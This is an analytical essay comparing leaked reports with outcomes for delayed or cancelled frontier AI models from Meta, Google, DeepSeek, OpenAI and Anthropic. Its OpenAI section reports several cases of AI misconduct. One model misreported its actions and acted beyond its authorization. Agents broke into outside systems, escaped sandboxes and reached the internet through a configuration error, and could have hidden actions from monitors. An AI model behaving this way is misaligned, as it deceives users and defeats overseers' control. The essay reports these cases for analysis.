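In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired Wang, its chief executive. His group, TBD Lab, began work on Avocado. In December, CNBC reported that Meta had moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. Meta had originally planned to release it at the end of 2025, according to Chang and Hsiao's *Meta reportedly delays Llama successor, shifts to closed-source AI amid internal reorganization*. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* quotes a Meta spokesperson,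 who told CNBC that training was "going according to plan" and had seen "no meaningful timing changes".

The dates suggest that the plan had changed. The New York Times later reported that TBD Lab finished pretraining only at the end of 2025, which would have left no time for post-training before a launch that year. The spokesperson's statement could still have been accurate if Meta had revised its schedule months earlier and was keeping to the new one.

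On 12 March 2026 the Times gave a fuller account, which The Indian Express reprinted. TBD Lab had begun post-training in January and set a target of mid-March, but Avocado had fallen behind the leading models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It beat Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year before, but not Gemini 3.0 from November. By that measure Meta was between four months and a year behind Google. Meta had delayed the release to at least May, and its AI leaders had discussed licensing Gemini for its products in the meantime. A Reuters source also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models and expected it in May or June, though the source may have been one of the people who spoke to the Times.

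Meta was much more modest in public than it had been about Behemoth. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had predicted that the company's models would "push the frontier in the next year or so", but in January he told investors only that the first ones would "be good" and show how quickly Meta was progressing. In March a spokesperson repeated this and said people would see the results "very soon". Investors who listened closely would have expected a respectable model that didn't lead the field, roughly what the insiders were describing.

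### Was Muse Spark Avocado?

Meta released a model called Muse Spark on 8 April. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) says that its code name was Avocado and that Wang's team had built it over the previous nine months. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) doesn't use the code name but also describes nine months spent rebuilding the company's pretraining. Muse Spark and Avocado are almost certainly the same project. There is a little doubt about whether Meta released everything it had planned under the Avocado name, since it said it was developing larger models. One of those may be the next model the Times mentioned, code-named Watermelon.

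Outsiders can therefore compare the leaks with what happened.

| Report | What it said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, December 2025 | release in the first quarter of 2026 | eight days late |
| Bloomberg, December 2025 | release in spring, possibly as a closed model | right on both |
| New York Times, March 2026 | release in May at the earliest | wrong, Meta released it on 8 April |
| New York Times, March 2026 | behind the leading models in coding | Meta acknowledged a gap |
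| New York Times and Reuters, March 2026 | between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0 | unconfirmed for the version tested in March |
| Axios, 6 April 2026 | Meta preparing to release the first models under Wang | right, two days later |

The Bloomberg forecast comes from *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), and the last entry comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Meta's "very soon" was closer to the actual date than either of the March reports, since Meta released the model 27 days later. The sources may still have been right about the plan, because Meta could have improved the model faster than it expected or decided to launch it despite its weaknesses. Unlike a leaked test result, which describes something that has already happened, a leaked date describes a plan that the company can still change.

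The leaks about quality held up better. In its announcement, Meta admitted to "current performance gaps" in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. In other areas the released model was stronger than the leaks may have suggested. *Life After Llama* reports that in Meta's own tests it led on a set of difficult health questions, with 42.8% against 40.1% for GPT-5.4, and narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of web research. These results don't contradict the Times, whose sources had described the reasoning, coding and writing of a version at least four weeks older. Meta also chose which results to emphasise.

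This record gives some support to the insiders who had called Behemoth disappointing a year earlier, though they may have been different people. The weakness in coding lasted well beyond Avocado's launch. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 without comparing it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune found that it trailed both companies' flagship models on a public coding leaderboard. Meta said that September's version 1.3 was significantly better at coding, and Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

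## Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R2

Meta never gave a public date for Avocado, so outsiders could tell that it was late only from leaks. Google named a month for its flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed it, and confirmed three months later that it wouldn't release the model at all. Outsiders expected the Chinese developer DeepSeek to release a model called R2 in 2025, and it didn't appear on the expected date either. DeepSeek had promised no date, however, so R2 may not be the same kind of failure.

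### A flagship promised for June

Google's main Gemini models come in two sizes, a small, fast and cheap one called Flash and a larger one called Pro. The company released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its developer conference in May 2026. It wrote in the announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, that the Pro version was "already being used internally" and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) dates this promise to 19 May. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also gave June as the release month on stage.

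"Look forward to" is weaker than a guarantee, but Google had named a model and a month, so anyone could check the outcome without a leak. By the end of June, Google had neither released the model nor given a new date. Its newest Pro model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, which the small 3.5 Flash already beat on several tests of coding and multi-step tasks.

### What Bloomberg's sources said

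On 16 July Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because Google was trying to improve it, particularly in coding. Google had updated the model's training data in late June for that purpose, but "the results were disappointing", according to the extract in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026).

Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* includes longer extracts from Bloomberg's report, which show how Bloomberg attributed its claims. Ten current and former employees described frustration inside Google and a fear of losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. For the weakness in coding, Bloomberg cited only "people familiar with the matter", who may have been some of the same ten, perhaps only two or three. The general claim that the project was in trouble therefore had better support than the technical explanation.

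Bloomberg described Gemini 3.5 Pro as "months behind schedule" when it was 16 days past the date Google had announced in May. Its sources were presumably measuring from an earlier internal target. If so, the announced date was already a postponement, and an outsider who knew only that date would have greatly underestimated the delay.

Some outlets went further than Bloomberg. Business Today (2026) wrote that Google was restarting the training process, and 9to5Google inferred that development had been through a "reset" between the conference and the missed launch. But the wording quoted from Bloomberg mentions only a change of data, which a developer can make in post-training without touching the pretrained model. A full restart is also unlikely to have produced the disappointing results, because Google changed the data in late June and Bloomberg's sources knew the outcome by 16 July, at most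 about three and a half weeks later. Meta's Behemoth would have needed around seven weeks for pretraining alone, and OpenAI had planned on about six months for Orion's large run. Google may have started again after those results, but no first-hand report confirms this.

Bloomberg's sources also blamed Google's organization. Several layers of managers had a say before a release because the company wanted to use each model in search, maps, YouTube and other products. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the Android team were all building AI coding tools, and two former employees said that competing factions had hindered co-founder Sergey Brin's efforts to move faster. A week later, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees linked the delays to poor morale. If these explanations are right, the trouble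 with 3.5 Pro was partly a failure of management, which makes it weaker evidence about what larger models or more training data can achieve.

### Google's replies and the fall in its shares

Google responded to the report by saying that it was "currently testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model, and other models with partners". It did not dispute the problem with coding or give a new date. On 21 July the company released three more small models and said that 3.5 Pro would be broadly available once it was ready, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Google also said that Gemini 4 was already in pretraining. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work at DeepMind, said 3.5 Pro should arrive "soon", according to Punto Informatico's *Google lancia Gemini 3.6 Flash, che fine ha fatto Gemini 3.5 Pro?*.

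Pichai was more open on that month's earnings call. In remarks reproduced in 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), he said that Google needed to improve at coding and that the next generation would require "much larger base models". This confirmed the weakness Bloomberg had reported, though Pichai didn't say that it was delaying 3.5 Pro.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 4% on the day of Bloomberg's report, according to Business Today, and were down nearly 6% by the following Tuesday. Siegler puts the company's value at $4.2 trillion, so a 4% fall is worth roughly $170 billion. Other news may have contributed, but even a tenth of that loss would be more than 30 times the $500 million that the Wall Street Journal had estimated for a six-month training run. The risk of such losses gives a listed company a strong motive to say little about a model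 in trouble, whatever the training cost.

When the price fell, investors had known for two weeks that Google had missed its date. If the report did cause the fall, they hadn't drawn the full conclusion from the company's silence, much like the receivers in the disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin. Investors may have reasonably assumed that a short delay meant only a little more testing.

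### The cancellation

On 7 August, SemiAnalysis claimed in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro, but gave no source. It had told clients on 9 July that "industry chatter" placed the model at roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was then more than seven months old. SemiAnalysis was also deeply pessimistic about Google in general, so a careful reader in August would have treated the cancellation as a plausible rumour.

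Other outlets continued to describe the model as late. On 13 August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) called it a promised update that Google had yet to deliver. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" on 3 September. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash.

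Google confirmed the cancellation on 30 September, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of its next generation. A spokesperson said that the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Reports of the statement give no reason, and neither does CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*, which repeated the cancellation in October. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* says the company "clearly chose to focus on developing Gemini 4 instead", but this is Engadget's inference.

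The Journal's account is the best available explanation. A Pro model has to be enough better than Flash to justify its higher running cost, and Google kept improving Flash, releasing version 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 at the start of September. In independent tests on DeepSWE v1.1, which measures whether a model can make working changes to existing software, 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each succeeded about 74% of the time. The average cost per task was $2.36 for Flash and $11.84 for Opus. A version of 3.5 Pro that would have looked respectable in May could therefore have been pointless to release by September.

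Flash was also easier to improve. The Journal's sources said it takes less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different ideas at once, while each change to Pro ties up more chips. Google could therefore make many attempts at a better Flash and keep the best, but fewer at a better Pro.

Google had used 3.5 Pro internally since May at the latest and tested it with partners in July. iFeng's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reports that a user posted screenshots that seemed to show the model on the public ranking Arena for 30 minutes. Google therefore seems to have shelved a model whose training was far advanced, as Meta did with Behemoth. Google was probably not hiding a success, because it badly needed a strong flagship and the lack of one had hurt its share price. It also never suggested that 3.5 Pro was too dangerous to release, the kind of reason OpenAI gave that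 month for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Official statements and the press compared

A reader who relied on Google's posts, earnings call and spokespeople would have reached different conclusions from one who also followed the press.

| Date in 2026 | From Google's statements alone | With press reports as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 3.5 Pro is in internal use and has just missed its date | the same |
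| 1 August | partners are testing it and it will come when ready; Google needs to improve in coding; Gemini 4 is in pretraining | it is months behind an internal schedule and new data hasn't fixed its coding, but it will probably still come |
| 1 October | Google has cancelled it without giving a reason; selected partners have Gemini 4 Argon | Google has cancelled it, perhaps by early August, probably because it improved too little on Flash |

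On 1 July the press added almost nothing, because nobody had yet published a leak. The missed date was the best evidence, and everyone could see it. The two readers' views differed most a month later. Google's statement that partners were testing the model was true as far as anyone knows, but it made the product sound nearly finished.

The second reader learned of serious trouble about 11 weeks before Google confirmed the cancellation, and could have read SemiAnalysis's claim roughly three weeks after that. Even so, neither reader had good reason on 1 August to expect Google to cancel the model, because the leaks about Avocado that spring had been just as negative and Meta had released it within a month.

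By October both readers knew the outcome, and press coverage added only a probable reason. Even the official confirmation came through a spokesperson's remarks to reporters, so the first reader would have needed to see them somewhere.

### Gemini 4 after the failure of 3.5 Pro

In August, the cancelled model seemed a bad sign for the next one. Google also reorganised DeepMind that month. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership, and several senior figures left, including Jeff Dean, who co-led the Gemini project. Kan and colleagues wrote that people excited about Gemini 4 would not have acted this way. They ranked Google eighth or ninth, didn't expect the new model to reverse its decline, and thought Google's chance of ever again having the best model had "dropped to zero".

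Argon arrived eight weeks later. Engadget reports that it tied with GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one score. Google's best model had ranked tenth on that index at the beginning of September. SemiAnalysis was therefore wrong about Gemini 4, at least at its launch. SemiAnalysis's bolder claim is harder to judge. Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026) summarises figures published by Google that put Argon first on the Vals Index, a set of tests covering finance, law, tax and coding. But Argon only tied with Astra on the broad Intelligence Index, which isn't enough to show that it is the best model in the world.

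The delay to 3.5 Pro did not indicate when Gemini 4 would arrive either. In July, 9to5Google expected Gemini 4 in November or December, based on past releases. Google released it to selected cybersecurity partners on 30 September and to paying customers worldwide on 13 October, the date of Pichai's post in Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

Coding is the one area where the failure may have predicted Argon's results. Argon trailed its rivals on two of the four coding tests that Google chose to publish. Google reported that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, only about four points above the independent result for 3.8 Flash, a far cheaper model. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since different people ran the tests. Still, they suggest that Google had some of the same difficulty making a large model better at coding than a small one, even though Argon improved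 on Flash by much more in other areas.

Gemini 3.5 Pro was a poor guide to Argon's overall quality because a failure in one project carries over to the next only if the two share its cause. Google was already pretraining Gemini 4 in July, while partners were still testing 3.5 Pro, and a spokesperson described Argon as larger than the earlier Pro models. A weakness in the training data for coding could easily have affected both models, but a base model that was too small would have affected only 3.5 Pro. Outsiders in August didn't know which of these had mattered more for 3.5 Pro, and many of the signs they relied on, such as resignations, had little to do with the new model's test results. Pichai told investors in July that he was confident about Gemini 4. He proved more accurate than the critics, but he had been just as positive about 3.5 Pro two months earlier.

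### The R2 that DeepSeek never promised

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. The name led people to expect an R2. In February, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 by early May and now wanted it out sooner. DeepSeek itself set no date. In March it denied a rumour that R2 would be released on the 17th, and in late May it released an updated version of R1. In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wasn't satisfied with R2's performance.

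In August the Financial Times gave a different explanation, again from unnamed people. It said that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on the Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems, and it couldn't complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. The newspaper's sources said the training problems were the main reason for the delay.

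DeepSeek didn't confirm the story. A week later it released V3.1, a single model that could either answer at once or reason first, and said it had designed the model's number format for a coming generation of Chinese chips. The company was evidently still interested in using Chinese chips, but the format doesn't show that it could train models on them.

R2 doesn't belong on a list of missed targets, because DeepSeek never publicly set one. If rumoured models counted, a developer's number of failures would depend on how much other people speculated about it, and the most famous companies would seem the least reliable. V3.1 also worked as a reasoning model without being called R2, just as OpenAI's Orion came out under a lower version number than people expected. Someone waiting for a model called R2 could have recorded a failure while using its replacement. DeepSeek may well have missed an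 internal deadline in May, but the evidence for both the deadline and the delay comes from leaks. In contrast, Google itself promised Gemini 3.5 Pro and confirmed that it was cancelled.

The reported run on Huawei's chips is useful evidence whatever DeepSeek had promised. If the Financial Times was right, a very capable team couldn't train a large model on Ascend chips in 2025, even with Huawei's help. The same chips could plausibly still be good enough for inference. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. Answering a user takes a much smaller group of chips, and if that group fails, another can take over the request.

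This matters for forecasts of Chinese AI because American export controls limit how many advanced Nvidia chips Chinese developers can buy. A forecaster who counts every Ascend chip as training capacity would overestimate how much computing power those developers can use for training. But one failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody could train a large model on the chips. DeepSeek had written its software for Nvidia hardware, and some of the difficulty may have come from switching. Engineers who had worked with Ascend from the start, or had a later version of Huawei's software, might have succeeded.

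## OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra and stops announced on safety grounds

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters why. Two days later, Google confirmed that it had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, but reports of its statement included no reason. Developers rarely explain on the record why they cancelled a model, and in the best documented cases they have done so only when the reason was safety.

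### What OpenAI said about the model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the cancellation on 28 September and that OpenAI confirmed it later that day. The Journal had interviewed Jain, so this was not an ordinary leak. Outsiders don't know whether the newspaper found the story and asked for comment or OpenAI offered it.

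Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays much of the Journal's article. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which Mother Jones describes as taking shortcuts to an easy answer instead of working thoroughly.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two parts of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

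Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. Plausibly, training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles also teaches it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. If so, the same training made the model both less lazy and more likely to exceed its limits.

Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A model that falls short of that bar could presumably still be acceptable for internal work, so OpenAI may have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

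OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI had once planned about six months for a large Orion training run, so the new version probably started from an existing pretrained model, perhaps GPT-6.1's, with different post-training. In that case, OpenAI lost some post-training work and a release date, but little of its investment in pretraining.

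### Figures for the old model, descriptions of the new one

OpenAI had published numbers when alignment improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a bait target that let them attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

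Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe the test results but give no figures. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports "higher levels" of deceptive behaviour and says the model misreported its actions in some tests. That description would fit a rise from 1% of tests to 2% or from 1% to 20%. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far the model was from the safety standard for release, or what that standard is.

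One innocent explanation for the difference is that OpenAI publishes a system card, a long document of test results, when it releases a model, and it never released this one. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on 29 September, the day after the cancellation, but it was about a new agent product called dots. OpenAI does publish some unfavourable results for models it sells. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that such models could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, at least when researchers told them to try.

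### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice that summer and autumn. The first stop came after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company then let workloads resume one by one, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

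On 7 August, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, at which a model can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the model's development and release. On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework that defines these levels. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

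On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If OpenAI never resumes the stopped run, it will be a very rare example of an abandoned run that the developer disclosed, and it will have ended for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

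OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October. Anyone who relied on the company's earlier statements could have believed for three weeks that its most advanced training was still on hold.

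The two pauses add up to 25 days. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 25 days without any progress would cost

14 × 25 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 point

The pauses probably cost less than this, because pretraining and smaller experiments could continue during at least the first of them. But this leaves out the longer hold on the largest run, which may have mattered more. OpenAI restarted that run on the day it says it began training the internal model that answered the Navier–Stokes problem about a week later. If they were the same run, the hold delayed one of OpenAI's greatest successes.

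### Where the reasons come from

The stops and delays covered so far divide sharply by who supplied the reason.

| Project | Reason for the stop or delay | Who gave the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, 2023 | weak performance | unnamed insiders |
| Orion, 2024 | too small an improvement for its cost | unnamed insiders |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | weak performance | unnamed insiders |
| Avocado, 2026 | behind rivals in internal tests | unnamed insiders |
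| Gemini 3.5 Pro, 2026 | too little improvement | unnamed insiders |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | more safety tests | Sam Altman |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | risk of cyberattacks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | security and monitoring | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | deception and exceeding its authority | OpenAI |

The 2025 case is the oldest safety delay in the table. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing a downloadable model indefinitely for further safety testing, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek version of a TechCrunch article. Anthropic also gave a security reason for postponing a pretraining run in the filing for its share sale.

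The division isn't perfect, since Sundar Pichai admitted that Google had to improve at coding, and Meta acknowledged gaps in the model it released from the Avocado project. But neither company gave these weaknesses as the official reason for a delay. The table also can't include safety stops that nobody announced or leaked, and journalists may look harder for stories of weak models.

Anyone who counts only official explanations will therefore overestimate how often safety is the reason. Suppose developers stop ten projects for weak performance and five for safety, and announce the reason for one of the performance stops and four of the safety stops. Safety would then account for 80% of the announced reasons but only a third of all stops.

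### Credit, incidents and real limits

Developers may announce safety stops because they bring credit. In September, Altman had just endorsed a call for the industry to slow down, and wrote that "pacing" would be "well worth this cost", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a convenient way for OpenAI to show its support for slowing down. It confirmed the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, where people might otherwise have asked why there was no new flagship.

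But OpenAI was not certain to get credit for these disclosures. When it disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A competitor could present the pause as a sign of poor control. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing products without safety standards approved by a third party when the company admitted that its newest model was more deceptive than the last. The admission could easily be used against OpenAI, so a wish for praise doesn't fully explain it.

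Incidents explain the timing of the training pauses better. Once a company's agents have broken into someone else's systems, it can't expect to control what is reported, and people will ask what it has done in response. However, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, whose development it slowed on 7 August, had no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. The 2025 postponement and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos weren't responses to a public incident either. In 2025 Altman had a different reason to speak, because OpenAI had planned to release the model the following week.

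It's also possible that safety work had come to determine when OpenAI could train or release a model. The company wrote in August that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its monitoring used extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covered. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

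These figures come from OpenAI, but some of the evidence comes from outside the company. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. During the September pause, OpenAI's test agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet.

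There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a real containment problem and that it delayed training. Incidents probably determined how soon the public heard about it. The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker, because outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the model. A real alignment problem is still the most likely reason for the cancellation, and the prospect of credit may have made OpenAI more willing to talk about it.

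A company that stops a project because the model performs poorly wins no praise for admitting it, and a disappointing model that stays inside the company harms nobody who might complain. The company therefore has neither of these motives to explain the stop, however common such failures are. The large share of safety reasons among official explanations is therefore very weak evidence of why projects usually stop.

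### Could safety be a cover for something else?

Sceptics suspect that a company can cite safety to excuse a stop it wanted for commercial or technical reasons. OpenAI had a commercial reason to slow down in September. Siddiqui (2026) reported on the 11th, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan just as Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with his staff. A developer that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a model, particularly one that works on long tasks and may use a lot of computing for each.

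This is evidence that OpenAI had a motive, but not that it acted on it. Between the report and the cancellation, OpenAI introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. If OpenAI were using safety as a pretext to conserve chips, it would have had reason to postpone those models too, unless they needed much less computing power to run.

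The technical version of the charge is that GPT-6.1 improved too little to justify a launch, as the Journal's sources said of Google's 3.5 Pro. This is harder to test, and outsiders can't rule it out without the test scores. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so dropping a minor update hurt it much less than losing a flagship hurt Google. But a company that wanted to hide a small improvement could have said it was focusing on the next version, without disclosing that its model misled users.

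On the day Altman announced the 2025 delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a downloadable model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI had hoped to have the best downloadable model, so it had a reason besides safety to want more time. An OpenAI vice president said the delayed model's capabilities were "phenomenal", but nobody outside the company could check. The timing alone is weak evidence against the safety explanation.

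In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and technical reasons overlap. An agent that claims to have tested a customer's software when it hasn't is both deceptive and a bad product. OpenAI could truthfully have said that the model wasn't reliable enough to sell. It chose instead to call the problem one of safety and alignment, which was also true and reflected better on the company.

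## Anthropic's postponed training run, its prospectus and an outside review

OpenAI was outsiders' only source for what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. That autumn, they got three accounts of Anthropic's unpublished work, written under different rules. Anthropic filed the public version of its share prospectus on 26 October, METR published a review of the company's internal data on 5 November, and Dario Amodei published an essay on 30 November. The prospectus and the essay described a large training run that Anthropic had postponed.

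### What the law makes a company disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the SEC. It must describe its business and finances, the main risks to investors, and any known trend that is likely to have a material effect on its results. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft confidentially, and the public first saw the document 21 weeks later.

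Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. To decide whether an event that may never happen is material, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect on the company. But a company has no general duty to publish every material fact. It can keep a trade secret if no rule specifically requires disclosure and if leaving the secret out doesn't make what the company publishes misleading.

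By this standard, the cost of a failed run would rarely be material to Anthropic. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. A run that cost $500 million, the Wall Street Journal's estimate for six months of training, would have used 0.4% of that.

Losing a product would matter far more. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $16.8 billion in the third, so new models brought in more than $9 billion whichever quarter the figure describes. Even a 10% chance of losing that much would outweigh the certain loss of a $500 million run. Anthropic would therefore probably have to warn investors if a failure left it with nothing new to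 sell, but it could lawfully keep quiet about a large failed run if another run produced a good model in time.

### What the prospectus disclosed

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, training a leading model takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars. The blog Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic as writing that it had "recently" postponed the pretraining of its next large base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights (the model's parameters) against theft. The passage was among the risk factors, where Anthropic also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals.

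The closest thing to a warning about failed training concerns computing power. Anthropic wrote that if it couldn't get enough, or didn't divide it well between its uses, "we may be unable to train models that remain competitive", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Neither that article nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions an abandoned run or a model that disappointed the company.

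Anthropic's warning describes something that might happen, and a company takes a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened this way. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against Alphabet go ahead partly because the company had already found a data security problem when it warned that such problems might occur. The wording is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had not recently suffered a failure large enough to matter to investors, but it is not evidence about smaller failures.

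Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it had spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi reproduces. No rule requires a company to itemise its unsuccessful research, so an investor can't tell how much of that total went on failed runs.

An investor can't judge this from the number of pages about risk either. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX, which also develops AI models, devoted 38 of more than 250. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public usually list a great many risks. Such warnings help protect a company if an investor later sues, so a long list may only reflect cautious lawyers.

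### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's summary of its access. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, data on how efficient its training had become, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews on an agreed range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

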